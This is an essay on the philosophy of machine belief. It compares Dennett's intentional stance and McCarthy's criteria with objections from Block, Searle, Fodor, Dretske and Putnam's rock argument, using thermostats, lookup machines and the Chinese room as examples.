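Dennett applied this to belief using the example of Life, the world of cells in which McCarthy placed his robots. One arrangement of five active cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. We could find where it will be after 400 steps by applying the rules to every cell 400 times, or we could simply predict that it will have moved 100 cells diagonally, which is correct unless it runs into something.

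Someone could build a computer out of gliders and other such arrangements and program it to play chess. An observer who didn't know what it was would see only a vast field of flickering dots. To predict its next move from the rules of Life, she would have to update a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. If she realised that it was playing chess, and knew which arrangements stood for which moves, she could predict its move by looking for a good one. Her prediction might fail because the program plays badly or because stray gliders damage the computer, but it would take far less work.

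A system has beliefs only if describing it in terms of beliefs and desires gives us the advantage. A compact description of another kind isn't enough. The bars have no beliefs, and the shortest description of a stone's behaviour doesn't mention any. Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?* that, on Dennett's view, we should ascribe beliefs only when they give us predictive power we can't feasibly get another way, and make them no more specific than our predictions require.

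*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a related condition for ascribing beliefs, which is that the beliefs should unite behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different signals, and no single chemical explanation covers all these cases and nothing else. In all of them, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. By this standard, there is little reason to ascribe beliefs to a single thermostat, because one mechanism explains everything it does. There is more reason to ascribe them to thermostats as a class, because they work in many different ways. McCarthy also gave this reason for thinking that ascribing beliefs to thermostats had some benefit.

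### What is left to choice

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series like frame E. Jones uses the rule for the bars and accepts that he will be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, so his rule is more complicated but wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real.

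If Jones and Brown each make a hundred one-pound bets at even odds, Jones will finish about £34 ahead and Brown £90. But if Brown's calculations take three times as long, Jones can place three hundred bets in the same time and finish £102 ahead. Jones can fairly reply that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

Each rule's length and error rate are facts about the rule and the data. Whether to accept more errors in exchange for a simpler rule depends on how much time we have and how much the errors matter. Someone who can't run her job on a time-sharing system may be satisfied with "It thinks I've used up my quota", even if this explanation is sometimes wrong. An engineer about to change the code will want something more accurate. Dennett thought that evolution and culture have made most of these choices for us, but pointed out that scientists also make them when they use Newton's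 mechanics instead of Einstein's.

Dennett accepted the surprising consequence that there might be no deeper fact about which of two interpretations describes a person's real beliefs. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently but predict her behaviour equally well for many years. Then Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Jones may be entitled to treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order for dinner.

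When asked whether his view was realism or instrumentalism, Dennett said it was clearer than either label. He also called it a mild realism, which seems fair, because the observer chooses which pattern to use but her choice doesn't make the pattern predict well.

### McCarthy's two criticisms

McCarthy thought that Dennett had defended ascribing mental qualities to machines in general, whereas he himself wanted criteria for ascribing particular qualities to particular machines. Suppose a time-sharing system treats a user with two terminals as two people. We can't determine from the rule "ascribe the beliefs it ought to have" whether the system believes there are two users or has beliefs only about terminals. With McCarthy's criteria, we can at least compare these answers by asking which set of beliefs accounts most economically for the system's changes of state.

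This was a reasonable complaint about the 1971 article, but it has less force against *True Believers*, which gives rules for ascribing particular beliefs. In that essay Dennett recommended McCarthy's paper for its discussion of these rules and borrowed its comparison with solving a cryptogram.

McCarthy also objected that Dennett seemed to credit chess programs with more than they had. The programs had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, which McCarthy thought explained many of their weaknesses. No program of the time could represent the thought that Black has a backward pawn, one that has fallen behind its neighbours, and that White may be able to cramp Black's position by putting pressure on that pawn. To do so, a program would have to derive such thoughts from the position and use them to decide which moves to examine.

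The disagreement is clearest in an example of Dennett's that Frankish repeats, in which a chess program's opponent says that the program thinks it should get its queen out early. For Dennett, this can be true even if nothing in the program represents it, as long as it describes a pattern in how the program plays. McCarthy also didn't require a machine to store the sentences it believes. But a program that merely tends to bring its queen out early can't use this "belief" to reason about a new position or explain its play, so McCarthy's criteria give us less reason to ascribe it.

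McCarthy similarly distinguished between believing a law of logic and merely using it. Dennett had argued that if we treat a mouse as rational, we must suppose that it believes what follows from its other beliefs, and in that sense shares our belief in logical truths. In McCarthy's view, many programs could infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", but to believe the rule they would need a language that could express statements about sentences.

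Dennett could be more cautious than McCarthy, who said that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. Dennett objected that the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently, so it believes at most that something is too something. He then imagined improving the thermostat so that it could recognise shivering people, understand when someone tells it that the room is cold, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do without changes to its internal organisation, and makes its states more definitely about heat and that particular room. Dennett concluded that although his criterion for belief concerns behaviour, it severely limits what the inside of a real believer can be like.

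### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes a machine that seems to escape those limits. Block considers typed conversations of at most, say, an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers list all those in which one side's replies are sensible, and store the list in the machine. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and replies with its next line.

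If you tell Block's machine that the bakery is shut and later ask where to buy bread, it might suggest the supermarket. You could predict its replies from the intentional stance as well as a person's. But it only searches a list, and Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. If a person could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, there would be 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ possible conversations after thirty turns, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Dennett had noticed the same difficulty with ordinary programs, which tend to become vastly more complicated when we make them do slightly more. He inferred that the brain must have some very efficient way of representing things. So if a real machine converses well for an hour, we can be confident that it isn't using Block's list. This makes behaviour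 good *evidence* of belief, but Dennett had made a stronger claim, that there is nothing more to believing something than being predictable in the right way. Even an imaginary machine can be a counterexample to that.

One could also object that an hour of typing is too narrow a test, since the improved thermostat had to see, hear and buy fuel. Block can extend the list to cover a lifetime of signals from cameras and microphones. The list would be unimaginably long, but still finite.

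A better reply is that the machine's answers express the intelligence of its programmers, much as a letter expresses its writer's beliefs, because they worked out what to say in every case. Block agreed that the intelligence was theirs. But anyone who gives this reply admits that it matters how a machine comes to behave as it does, not only how well we can predict it. The remaining option is to accept that the machine has beliefs and distrust our intuitions about something so unlike anything we have met.

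This objection applies less to McCarthy because his test takes the machine's internal states into account. His two noughts-and-crosses programs are a small version of the same case. They make identical moves, but he attributed a simple kind of free will only to the one that doesn't look up its moves in a table.

The same approach might work for belief. When an engineer corrects an outdated quota in a time-sharing system, everything that depends on the quota changes too. Block's machine has no such record of whether the bakery is shut. To change what the machine says about the bakery without telling it anything, the engineer would have to rewrite a vast number of stored conversations one by one. McCarthy's criteria don't explicitly require a belief to correspond to a single record, and a determined interpreter might find a belief predicate that fits the machine fairly well. But McCarthy could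 add this requirement without abandoning his approach, whereas someone who cares only about behaviour could not.

### Attempts to measure the stance

Laurent Orseau and colleagues tried to turn Dennett's question into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compared describing a system as a *device*, which follows a rule that directly links its inputs to its outputs, with describing it as an *agent*, which does whatever best serves some goal. They gave each possible device and agent an initial probability, then used Bayes' rule to calculate from the system's behaviour how likely it was to be one or the other. For example, if the two kinds are equally likely at first, and the agents as a group make the observed behaviour a hundred times as probable as the devices do, the probability that the system is an agent is 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

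Orseau and colleagues illustrated the method with the paths of an object moving around a small grid. The result depends on the initial probabilities, so the method still involves the element of choice that Dennett described, but it makes that choice explicit.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), measured how much assuming that a system has a particular goal helps us predict its behaviour. Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If we know nothing about mice, we can only guess. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, knowing its goal removes all our uncertainty, which is one bit per choice. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, knowing its goal removes 1 − *H*(0.8), or about 0.28 bits. In small experiments, the score fell as the researchers made a system's behaviour more random. It also fell as they made the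 goal easier to reach, since knowing that a system has an easy goal helps us less in predicting what it will do.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from simpler tasks, then checked whether it fully used them on a harder task, such as building a tower from blocks whose heights it had to measure. Most of the models did not, and encouraging them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

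These methods measure the pursuit of goals more directly than belief, and because they rely on behaviour, they would have trouble with Block's machine. The machine only matches inputs to stored outputs, so it is a device in the strictest sense. But if it behaved just as a person does, Orseau's method would have to give both the same probability of being an agent.

Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter test of whether a system has one of Dennett's patterns. Under this test, a system has the pattern only if a short program could interpret the physical system as having it. For Shoham's airline program, the interpreter would need little more than instructions for reading the database. For Block's machine, it would have to work out from the conversation so far what a person who had said the same things would believe. Such a program would itself need to understand conversation, so it is unlikely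 to be short.

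## Searle and the representationalists: why a useful description may not be a true one

Dennett thought that a machine has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well enough by treating it as a rational agent. John Searle denied this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He thought people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of our purposes, and we naturally describe them in words that apply to us. The door opens when someone approaches because people wanted a door that would. Saying that it "knows" when to open is a quick way to explain what it does, but Searle didn't think the door literally knows anything.

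Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske also thought a believer must be more than predictable. Unlike Searle, they set conditions that a suitable computer might meet.

### The argument from the thermostat

Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. He took McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs as a sign of what was wrong with strong AI. In a later book, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, he called the remark his all-time favourite exaggerated claim about computers.

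His argument has four premises:

1. A science of the mind must distinguish systems that have minds from systems that don't.
2. The difference must lie in the systems themselves. If it depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.
3. People have beliefs, while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't.
4. According to McCarthy, thermostats have beliefs in the same sense as people do.

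If the third and fourth premises are true, McCarthy's theory is false. Searle added that if McCarthy were right, minds would be everywhere, and strong AI could not explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver. Strong AI would then fail as a science of the mind under the first premise.

Searle said he was asserting the third premise without argument. This is defensible, since a biologist can reject a definition of "fish" that includes cows without first proving that cows aren't fish. But people were once equally sure that whales were fish, and changed their minds when they had a better theory. The premise therefore counts against McCarthy only if we are more confident that thermostats have no beliefs than we are in any theory that implies they do, as most people probably are.

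Searle also pointed out that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. A thermostat can't believe anxiously that the room is too cold. This is a good reason to doubt that a thermostat is much like a human believer, but a weaker objection to machines in general. For example, a program that assigns a probability to each of its stored sentences has something like strong and weak beliefs.

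Searle's claim that McCarthy's view would put minds everywhere is less convincing. Searle wrote as if, on that view, most of the machines in a room had beliefs, including the tape recorder and the light switch. McCarthy had ascribed beliefs only to most machines that can solve problems, and stones have none by his criteria, so he did draw a line, though not where Searle would. The second premise is more troublesome for McCarthy, since he judged a set of beliefs partly by whether it agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe.

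### Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compared three uses of the word "thirsty". A woman who has drunk nothing all day is thirsty. We might also call a lawn thirsty if nobody has watered it for a week. The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty.

The woman has *intrinsic* intentionality. Her desire for a drink is about drinking, whatever anyone else thinks. The French sentence has *derived* intentionality, because it really means something, but only because people use it that way. The lawn has only *as-if* intentionality. It behaves in some ways as if it wanted water, just as a river behaves as if it wanted to reach the sea, but Searle did not regard this as a kind of intentionality.

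Machines can have derived intentionality. Suppose the display on a thermostat reads 20 degrees when the room is at 17. Because people designed the display to show the temperature and use it that way, the reading is about the temperature, and it is wrong. If we add that the thermostat *thinks* the room is at 20 degrees, we are describing it as if it had a mind. SIUE's *Searle*, a university course page, similarly explains that when a chess computer "wants" to take a bishop, any intentionality it has depends on its programmer's.

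Searle can use this distinction to answer the argument from debugging. An engineer who suspects that a time-sharing system has a false belief about a user's quota may find a real error, such as an outdated number in its memory. But a misprinted railway timetable also contains a real error about the trains, and nobody thinks that the timetable has beliefs.

Dennett objected that human intentionality is derived too. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", he imagined someone who wants to survive into the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to look after his hibernating body. The robot has to make plans that its builder could not foresee, yet its aims derive from his. Dennett thought we are in a similar position, because natural selection shaped our brains in ways that tended to preserve our genes. Searle can reply that natural selection has no purposes, so we can't have derived ours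 from it as the robot derives its aims from its builder. That is a real difference, but it is not obvious why having a maker with a mind should prevent a robot's states from having intentionality of their own.

McCarthy liked Dennett's essay. In a letter thanking him for it, McCarthy (1986) said he had never heard the phrase "derived intentionality" and asked who had invented it.

### What the Chinese room adds

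McCarthy could concede that thermostats have no beliefs and still say that more complicated programs do. Searle meant his best-known argument, the Chinese room, to rule this out for every program, however complicated.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know that one batch is a story, that another is a list of questions about it, and that the symbols he sends out are answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. Suppose the story is about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, and someone asks whether the man ate it. Searle sends out the Chinese for "no", but he doesn't believe that the man left the hamburger uneaten, because he has no idea that the symbols are about a man or a hamburger.

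Searle concluded that a computer can't have such a belief just by running a program, since he could follow the same program without having it. McCarthy (1990), in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium*, listed the four axioms on which Searle later based the argument:

- Brains cause minds.
- Syntax, the form of symbols, is not sufficient for semantics, their meaning.
- Programs are defined entirely by their form.
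- Minds have contents that mean something.

It follows that no program is enough by itself to give a system a mind.

If the argument works, it also answers anyone who says that computers understand a little. Searle said he understood English well, French less well, German still less, and Chinese not at all. He argued that a computer understands stories no better than he understands Chinese.

### McCarthy's replies

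In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) answered the thermostat argument by denying that his view puts minds everywhere. He did not ascribe beliefs to telephones, light switches or calculators. He held that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when doing so is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, and when the beliefs satisfy conditions like those in his 1979 paper. Thermostats sometimes qualify, as when we tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child already knows how to fool people and can apply the same idea to the thermostat.

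On this reply, a theory of mind must still draw a line, but Searle is mistaken to assume that thermostats fall on the wrong side of it. The reply does little to satisfy his requirement that the line not depend on the observer, because people know different amounts about thermostats, and an engineer doesn't need the candle explanation.

McCarthy also compared ascribing beliefs to thermostats with treating 0 and 1 as numbers. Nobody would need numbers if every collection had at most one member, but mathematicians include 0 and 1 because the theory of numbers is simpler with them. A theory of belief should likewise cover simple cases as well as interesting ones.

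McCarthy's comparison with zero, which is fully a number but has few interesting properties of its own, suggests that a thermostat might have genuine beliefs, but only three of them and no ability to reason. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he wrote that present machines have "rather varied little minds". People sometimes put this reply in terms of degrees instead, so that a thermostat believes things only slightly and a person believes them fully. Both versions answer the worry that giving a thermostat three beliefs would erase the line between it and a person. A person has a vast number of beliefs, connects them with one another and has beliefs about them, and a science of the mind could study those differences. But neither version answers Searle's claim that the thermostat has no beliefs at all.

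McCarthy replied to the Chinese room argument that Searle had looked for understanding in the wrong process. An interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions of another program. The AGENT-0 interpreter can run Shoham's airline program, but it could also run a program for a welding robot. If anything here has beliefs about the seats on flight 293, the airline program does, not the interpreter. Searle is the interpreter in the room, and McCarthy thought that the process he carries out might understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't, provided it also meets the other conditions for understanding.

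Searle had considered a similar reply, that the whole room understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. McCarthy denied that this settles the matter. He compared the man and the Chinese-speaking process to Mr Hyde and Dr Jekyll, who share a body but not necessarily their knowledge. In an unpublished draft, *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989), he remarked that if people ordinarily ran several independent minds, we might have to say that Searle3 wrote the paper over the objections of Searle1 and Searle2. Because we have only ever met one mind per body, we assume that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him does.

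This shows a gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that the Chinese-speaking process understands anything. Searle replied that such a process knows only that one squiggle follows another, whereas he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. McCarthy thought this underestimated what the rules would have to contain. In his symposium notes, he excludes rules that merely react to key words and requires a program that responds as though it knew what an educated Chinese person knows. In practice, such a program would need a large store of facts, including facts about restaurants, separate from its methods for using them. Searle could say that these facts are just more squiggles, so the dispute is ultimately about what would make them mean something.

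Searle argued that nothing about the symbols themselves could fix what they mean. He could interpret them as chess moves, he said, while an onlooker read them as predictions about the stock market. McCarthy called this an empirical mistake. If someone takes the character for "dog" to mean IBM in one sentence, it must mean IBM in every other sentence too, and the reading soon stops making sense. He expected the same of a computer's memory. If one set of beliefs and goals accounts for a rich variety of behaviour, he thought it very unlikely that a substantially different set would also account for it. If he is right, the observer is not free to choose which beliefs to ascribe, and McCarthy can meet Searle's second premise.

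Even then, McCarthy called it "optional" to say that the system really has these beliefs, adding that we have no better basis for ascribing mental states to each other. Searle thought this missed the point, because he was asking what we ascribe to people when we say they believe something, not how we know they do. In notes on Searle, McCarthy (1986) answered that our everyday mental concepts describe a structure we infer from behaviour. Children learn to apply them without knowing about neurons. If McCarthy was right about these concepts, Searle can't assume that they refer to something only brains produce.

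### Fodor's condition: representations that combine

Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal representation of it that is used in the right way. On this view, a person believes the bakery is shut if she has a representation with that meaning and it plays the role of a belief in her reasoning and action. Fodor, who defended this view in *Psychosemantics* (1987), thought the representations form a language of thought.

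Fodor's main reason was that thoughts seem to have parts. Anyone who can think that the baker owes the grocer money can also think that the grocer owes the baker money. This is easy to explain if both thoughts are built from the same representations in a different order. This idea also explains how a physical system can reason. A mechanism that responds only to the shapes of "p" and "if p then q" can produce "q", which will be true whenever the first two are.

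By Fodor's standard, a thermostat's "beliefs" are sentences that we supply. The state we call its belief has no parts that correspond to the words in a sentence, and the thermostat can't combine that state with another to reach a conclusion.

A delivery program might store the sentences "All shops on Mill Street are shut" and "The bakery is on Mill Street", infer that the bakery is shut, and remove it from the route. This program meets the structural half of Fodor's condition because it has representations with parts and uses them in reasoning. Fodor did not require it to represent every rule it follows. A chess program can follow its instructions without storing them as thoughts, but it must represent the positions it reasons about.

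The condition also requires that the representations mean something. Replying to Searle in 1980, Fodor agreed that running the right program is not enough, but he suggested that symbols could get their meaning from the right causal connections with the world. In *Psychosemantics* he tried to specify those connections. Roughly, a symbol means *horse* if horses cause it and other things cause it only because horses do. A cow seen on a dark night may also cause the symbol, but it wouldn't if horses didn't. Horses would still cause it if cows didn't, so the symbol means *horse* and applying it to a cow is a mistake.

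If a clerk types in everything the delivery program stores about the bakery, the program's symbol for the bakery is connected with it only through the clerk. It isn't clear whether that is enough for the symbol to be about the bakery. People also know about many things, such as Julius Caesar, only through others, but they can usually connect some of their other concepts with things they have seen. The case would be stronger for a delivery robot with cameras.

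Searle also imagined that some of the Chinese symbols reaching him come from a robot's camera and that some of those he sends out move its arms. He would still understand none of them. But this again assumes that any understanding must be his, so McCarthy's reply still applies.

### Dretske's condition: content that makes a difference

A soprano can shatter a glass by singing a word at the right pitch, but the word's meaning doesn't help to break the glass. Dretske used this example in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) to raise a problem about belief. If a state in someone's head is a belief, its meaning should help to explain the behavior the state causes.

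He thought learning makes this possible. Suppose a dog hears the biscuit drawer open. At first the sound produces a state in its brain that has no particular effect on its movements. The dog happens to run to the kitchen a few times when the drawer opens, and gets a biscuit. Its brain then changes so that the state makes it run to the kitchen. It changes this way because the state indicated that the biscuit drawer was open. If the state had indicated that the cutlery drawer was open, running to the kitchen would have brought no biscuit and the dog wouldn't have learned to do it. So what the state indicates helps explain why it now causes the dog to run. The state has also acquired the job of indicating this, so if a recording of the drawer fools the dog, it has a false belief.

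In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the furnace. Dretske distinguished the cause that triggers this process, the falling temperature, from the cause that set it up, someone connecting the strip to the furnace. The strip's response to temperature helps explain why it controls the furnace, but only because the person who connected it knew about that response. The thermostat has learned nothing, so by Dretske's test it has no beliefs.

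The same problem applies to the delivery program, even though it reasons. A programmer made the sentence "The bakery is shut" remove the bakery from the route because she knew what the sentence meant. Its meaning therefore explains the program's behaviour through her understanding. The case would be different if the program started without this rule and learned, after several wasted trips, that a lowered shutter in its camera image went with failed deliveries. What the image indicated would then help explain why the program skips the stop.

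Fodor's and Dretske's conditions can give opposite results. A program that reasons with sentences may have the structure Fodor requires without having learned anything. A heating controller that learns to respond to a single signal may meet Dretske's condition even though it has no representations it can combine.

Dretske's condition is also hard for animals to meet. He did not think beliefs explain a moth's inborn dive away from a bat, because natural selection, not the moth's own learning, connected the bat's sound with the dive. Many philosophers find it hard to accept another implication of the condition: if a cell-for-cell copy of the dog appeared by accident and ran to the kitchen at the sound of the drawer, it would at first have no belief about it.

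### What would count as a real machine belief

Searle accepted that machines can think, since we are machines ourselves, and he said that an artificial nervous system enough like ours could think as well. Other materials might also work, just as some chemistry other than chlorophyll's might support photosynthesis. But he required the machine to have causal powers equal to the brain's.

Searle argued that copying the pattern of activity in a brain is not enough to produce understanding. He imagined a man operating water pipes and valves that correspond to every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. A simulated fire burns nothing, he argued, so we shouldn't expect a simulated understanding to understand anything. But a game of chess between two programs is a real game of chess, and Searle's comparison doesn't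 establish whether belief is more like fire or more like chess. He also never said which of the brain's powers produce belief, so an engineer who had built a machine from new materials would have no way to check whether it had them.

By Fodor's standard, she should find out whether the machine's representations have parts, whether it reasons with them and how they connect to the things they are supposed to be about. By Dretske's, she should also ask how the machine came to use its states as it does. This history could matter if she took the program from a robot that had learned about shutters and copied it into a new robot. On Fodor's account, the new robot could have the same beliefs at once, because only its present structure and causal connections count. Dretske would have to decide whether the first robot's learning counts as part of the second one's history.

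## Whether the same machine can be given any beliefs we like

Searle wanted the difference between systems with and without minds to lie in the systems themselves. Machine beliefs could not meet this requirement if many incompatible sets of beliefs fitted the same machine equally well, because its physical states would not determine which set it had and we would have to choose one.

### A thermostat that wants the wrong temperature

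McCarthy's thermostat believes the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and wants it to be OK. Suppose someone says that it has the first two beliefs the wrong way round, and that it wants the temperature to be as far as possible from the setting:

| What the thermostat does | McCarthy's explanation | The rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the heat on in a cold room | It believes the room is too cold and wants to warm it to the setting | It believes the room is too hot and wants to make it hotter still |
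| Turns the heat off in a hot room | It believes the room is too hot and wants to cool it to the setting | It believes the room is too cold and wants to make it colder still |
| Leaves the heat alone near the setting | It believes the room is OK and has no reason to act | It believes the room is OK, and leaving the heat alone will let the temperature move away |

The rival explanation accounts for everything the thermostat does. It implies that the thermostat is mistaken every time it switches and never gets what it wants, but the thermostat can still be rational, because McCarthy's criterion of rational action requires only that a machine do what it *believes* will achieve its goals. Since we ascribe the beliefs and the goals together, we can always pair a strange belief with a strange goal that explains the same behavior, so rational action alone doesn't determine what a machine believes.

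Consistency and economy don't rule out the rival explanation either, because both explanations give the thermostat three possible beliefs, held one at a time, and a single goal. McCarthy's requirement that beliefs change in a reasonable way does rule it out. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he wanted new beliefs about the environment to be observations, based on information that reaches the machine through its inputs. The thermostat's sensor normally moves to a certain position only when the room is cold, so it would be wrong to call this an observation that the room is hot.

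McCarthy didn't require a machine's beliefs to be true, so someone could defend the rival account by saying that the sensor is faulty, but they would then have to say the same of every thermostat ever made. The rival account also has the absurd result that a thermostat is right about the room only when somebody tampers with it. Suppose a child holds a candle under the thermostat in a cold room and the heat goes off. We would normally say that she has fooled it into thinking the room is hot, but on the rival account it now correctly believes the room is too cold.

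McCarthy held that a machine believes something if all the reasonably good belief predicates ascribe that belief to it. If the rival predicate were as good as his own, the two would agree on only one of the thermostat's three beliefs. The thermostat could then believe that the room was OK, but never that it was too cold or too hot. So the beliefs a machine has depend on how many good rival predicates there are.

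### Why McCarthy expected only one good answer

McCarthy thought that good rival interpretations would be rare. In a 1986 letter to Dennett, he said that machines with more than one interpretation are misleading examples, because they arise only when the problem has some symmetry. The thermostat has such a symmetry, since we can swap "hot" and "cold" and reverse the goal without changing anything else.

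One extra ability can make one set of beliefs a simpler explanation of a machine's behavior than another. Suppose a heating controller also drains the water pipes when the temperature falls close to freezing. We can explain this by saying that it believes the pipes are about to freeze and wants to protect them. Someone who says that it believes the house is very hot has to add another belief, perhaps that heat makes pipes freeze. Each new ability requires another such addition, so this second explanation becomes more and more complicated.

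McCarthy's main argument was a comparison with cryptograms, which almost never have two solutions unless they are very short. In a draft letter to *Scientific American*, McCarthy (1990) put the limit for English at about 20 letters, if the cipher replaces each letter with another throughout. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Such a cipher has 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. A letter chosen at random carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits of information, but McCarthy noted that written English carries only about one bit per letter, so only about one in 2^(3.7*n*) strings of *n* letters is sensible English. If wrong keys produce random strings, about 2^(88 − 3.7*n*) of them should produce a sensible message. This number falls to one at about 24 letters and to about 10⁻¹⁸ at 40 letters, where a second solution is very unlikely.

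McCarthy gave Dennett two exceptions and left him to find the second solution to each. One was "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit", meaning "The prisoner is dead, he said nothing". It has 30 letters, but the *m* occurs only once, so the cryptogram could equally well be decoded with "fort" (strong) in place of "mort". The estimate above doesn't cover such cases, because two keys that differ in one rare letter produce almost the same text. McCarthy accepted that an interpretation may be uncertain in minor details, but he denied that an elaborate robot would have two substantially different ones, which he thought as unlikely as all the air in a room collecting at one end.

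By this comparison, a thermostat is a very short cryptogram. In a letter to Hilary Putnam, McCarthy (1979) pointed out that there won't be any good simple examples of a symbol with a unique meaning, because uniqueness depends on a large amount of data. The same presumably holds for beliefs, so the machines that are easiest to study are the worst for testing his claim.

McCarthy described a better test. Suppose we design a program that stores sentences, draws conclusions from them and does what it concludes will advance its goals. The sentences we built in give us an independent idea of what the program believes. McCarthy hoped that his criteria would support ascribing these beliefs to it, and said we would be "somewhat embarassed" if they supported an entirely different set equally well or better. He did not prove that this can't happen, but he argued that if radically different ascriptions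 were often equally good, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what our acquaintances believe. This is some evidence, but we might fail to notice such ambiguities because we all interpret people in the same way.

McCarthy recognised another limit to the comparison. A cryptogram has a unique solution only if the key is much shorter than the message. Suppose the key can shift each letter by a different amount. The word KITE could then stand for SHUT, if the shifts are 18, 1, 25 and 11 places, or for OPEN, if they are 22, 19, 15 and 17. It could stand for any other four-letter word too, so the solver can't work out the message from the cryptogram and has to supply one.

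### A rock that runs any program

Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that we can match any ordinary physical object to any program in much this way. The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine like Block's drink machine, with a limited number of states and a rule for what follows each. Putnam's basic argument concerns automata without inputs or outputs, so each state always leads to the same next state.

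His example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. To show that a rock runs it from 12:00 to 12:07, we divide the time into seven one-minute intervals. We call the whole range of exact physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute *s*₁, the range for the second minute *s*₂, and so on. Putnam argued that radiation from its surroundings keeps changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same state twice and these ranges don't overlap. We can therefore match them to the automaton's states however we like. The last column of this table matches them to a series of states that a thermostat might go through:

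| Minute starting | Rock's state | Putnam's automaton | A thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s*₁ | A | Too cold |
| 12:01 | *s*₂ | B | OK |
| 12:02 | *s*₃ | A | OK |
| 12:03 | *s*₄ | B | Too hot |
| 12:04 | *s*₅ | A | OK |
| 12:05 | *s*₆ | B | OK |
| 12:06 | *s*₇ | A | Too cold |

We complete the match with Putnam's automaton by saying that the rock is in state A whenever it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state B whenever it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, and for any length of time.

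If this is enough for running a program, functionalists face a problem. Suppose that running a certain complicated program is enough for having a mind. Every rock would run that program, so every rock would have a mind. *Computation, implementation, cognition* adds that your brain would also run infinitely many programs at once, each constituting a different mind.

Searle made a similar claim, with less detail, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any the brain runs.

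Searle thought this problem arose from how we define computers. People say that trained pigeons could form a computer, because we define a computer as anything whose states we can label with 0s and 1s. We define a carburettor by its physical effects, so nobody claims to be able to make one out of pigeons. Searle concluded that nobody can discover that an object is a computer by studying its physics, because its computational states depend on how an observer labels them. He added that this makes Fodor's language of thought incoherent, since something is a sentence only for someone who uses it as one.

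### Which programs a rock really runs

Chalmers argued that Putnam had matched the program only to what the rock happened to do. An object runs a program only if it *would* also make the right transitions in other circumstances. Chalmers didn't rely on the objection that "*s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" isn't a natural state of a rock, because he doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would block Putnam's argument.

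Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. First, the transitions that did occur weren't reliable, because if a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a physical state that isn't on our list. Second, the automaton may have states that never came up. If its full rule is that A and B alternate and so do C and D, the rock must also have a state that counts as C and would lead to one that counts as D, but Putnam's method doesn't provide such a state.

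Chalmers showed that this repair isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We match the clock's states to the automaton's states ABAB... when the dial is at 1 and to CDCD... when it is at 2. Every transition is then reliable, including those that never occur. Most physical objects contain something that can serve as a dial, such as marks on a rock, and probably something that can serve as a clock. Putnam's result therefore still holds almost unchanged for automata without inputs.

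Chalmers concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since what a person does next depends on what happens to her. The thermostat's next state also depends on its inputs. If someone had opened a window at 12:02, it would soon have gone into its "too cold" state. The rock in our table would have gone through the same states whatever happened to the room, so it was never running the thermostat's program. We had only labelled its states to match the thermostat's.

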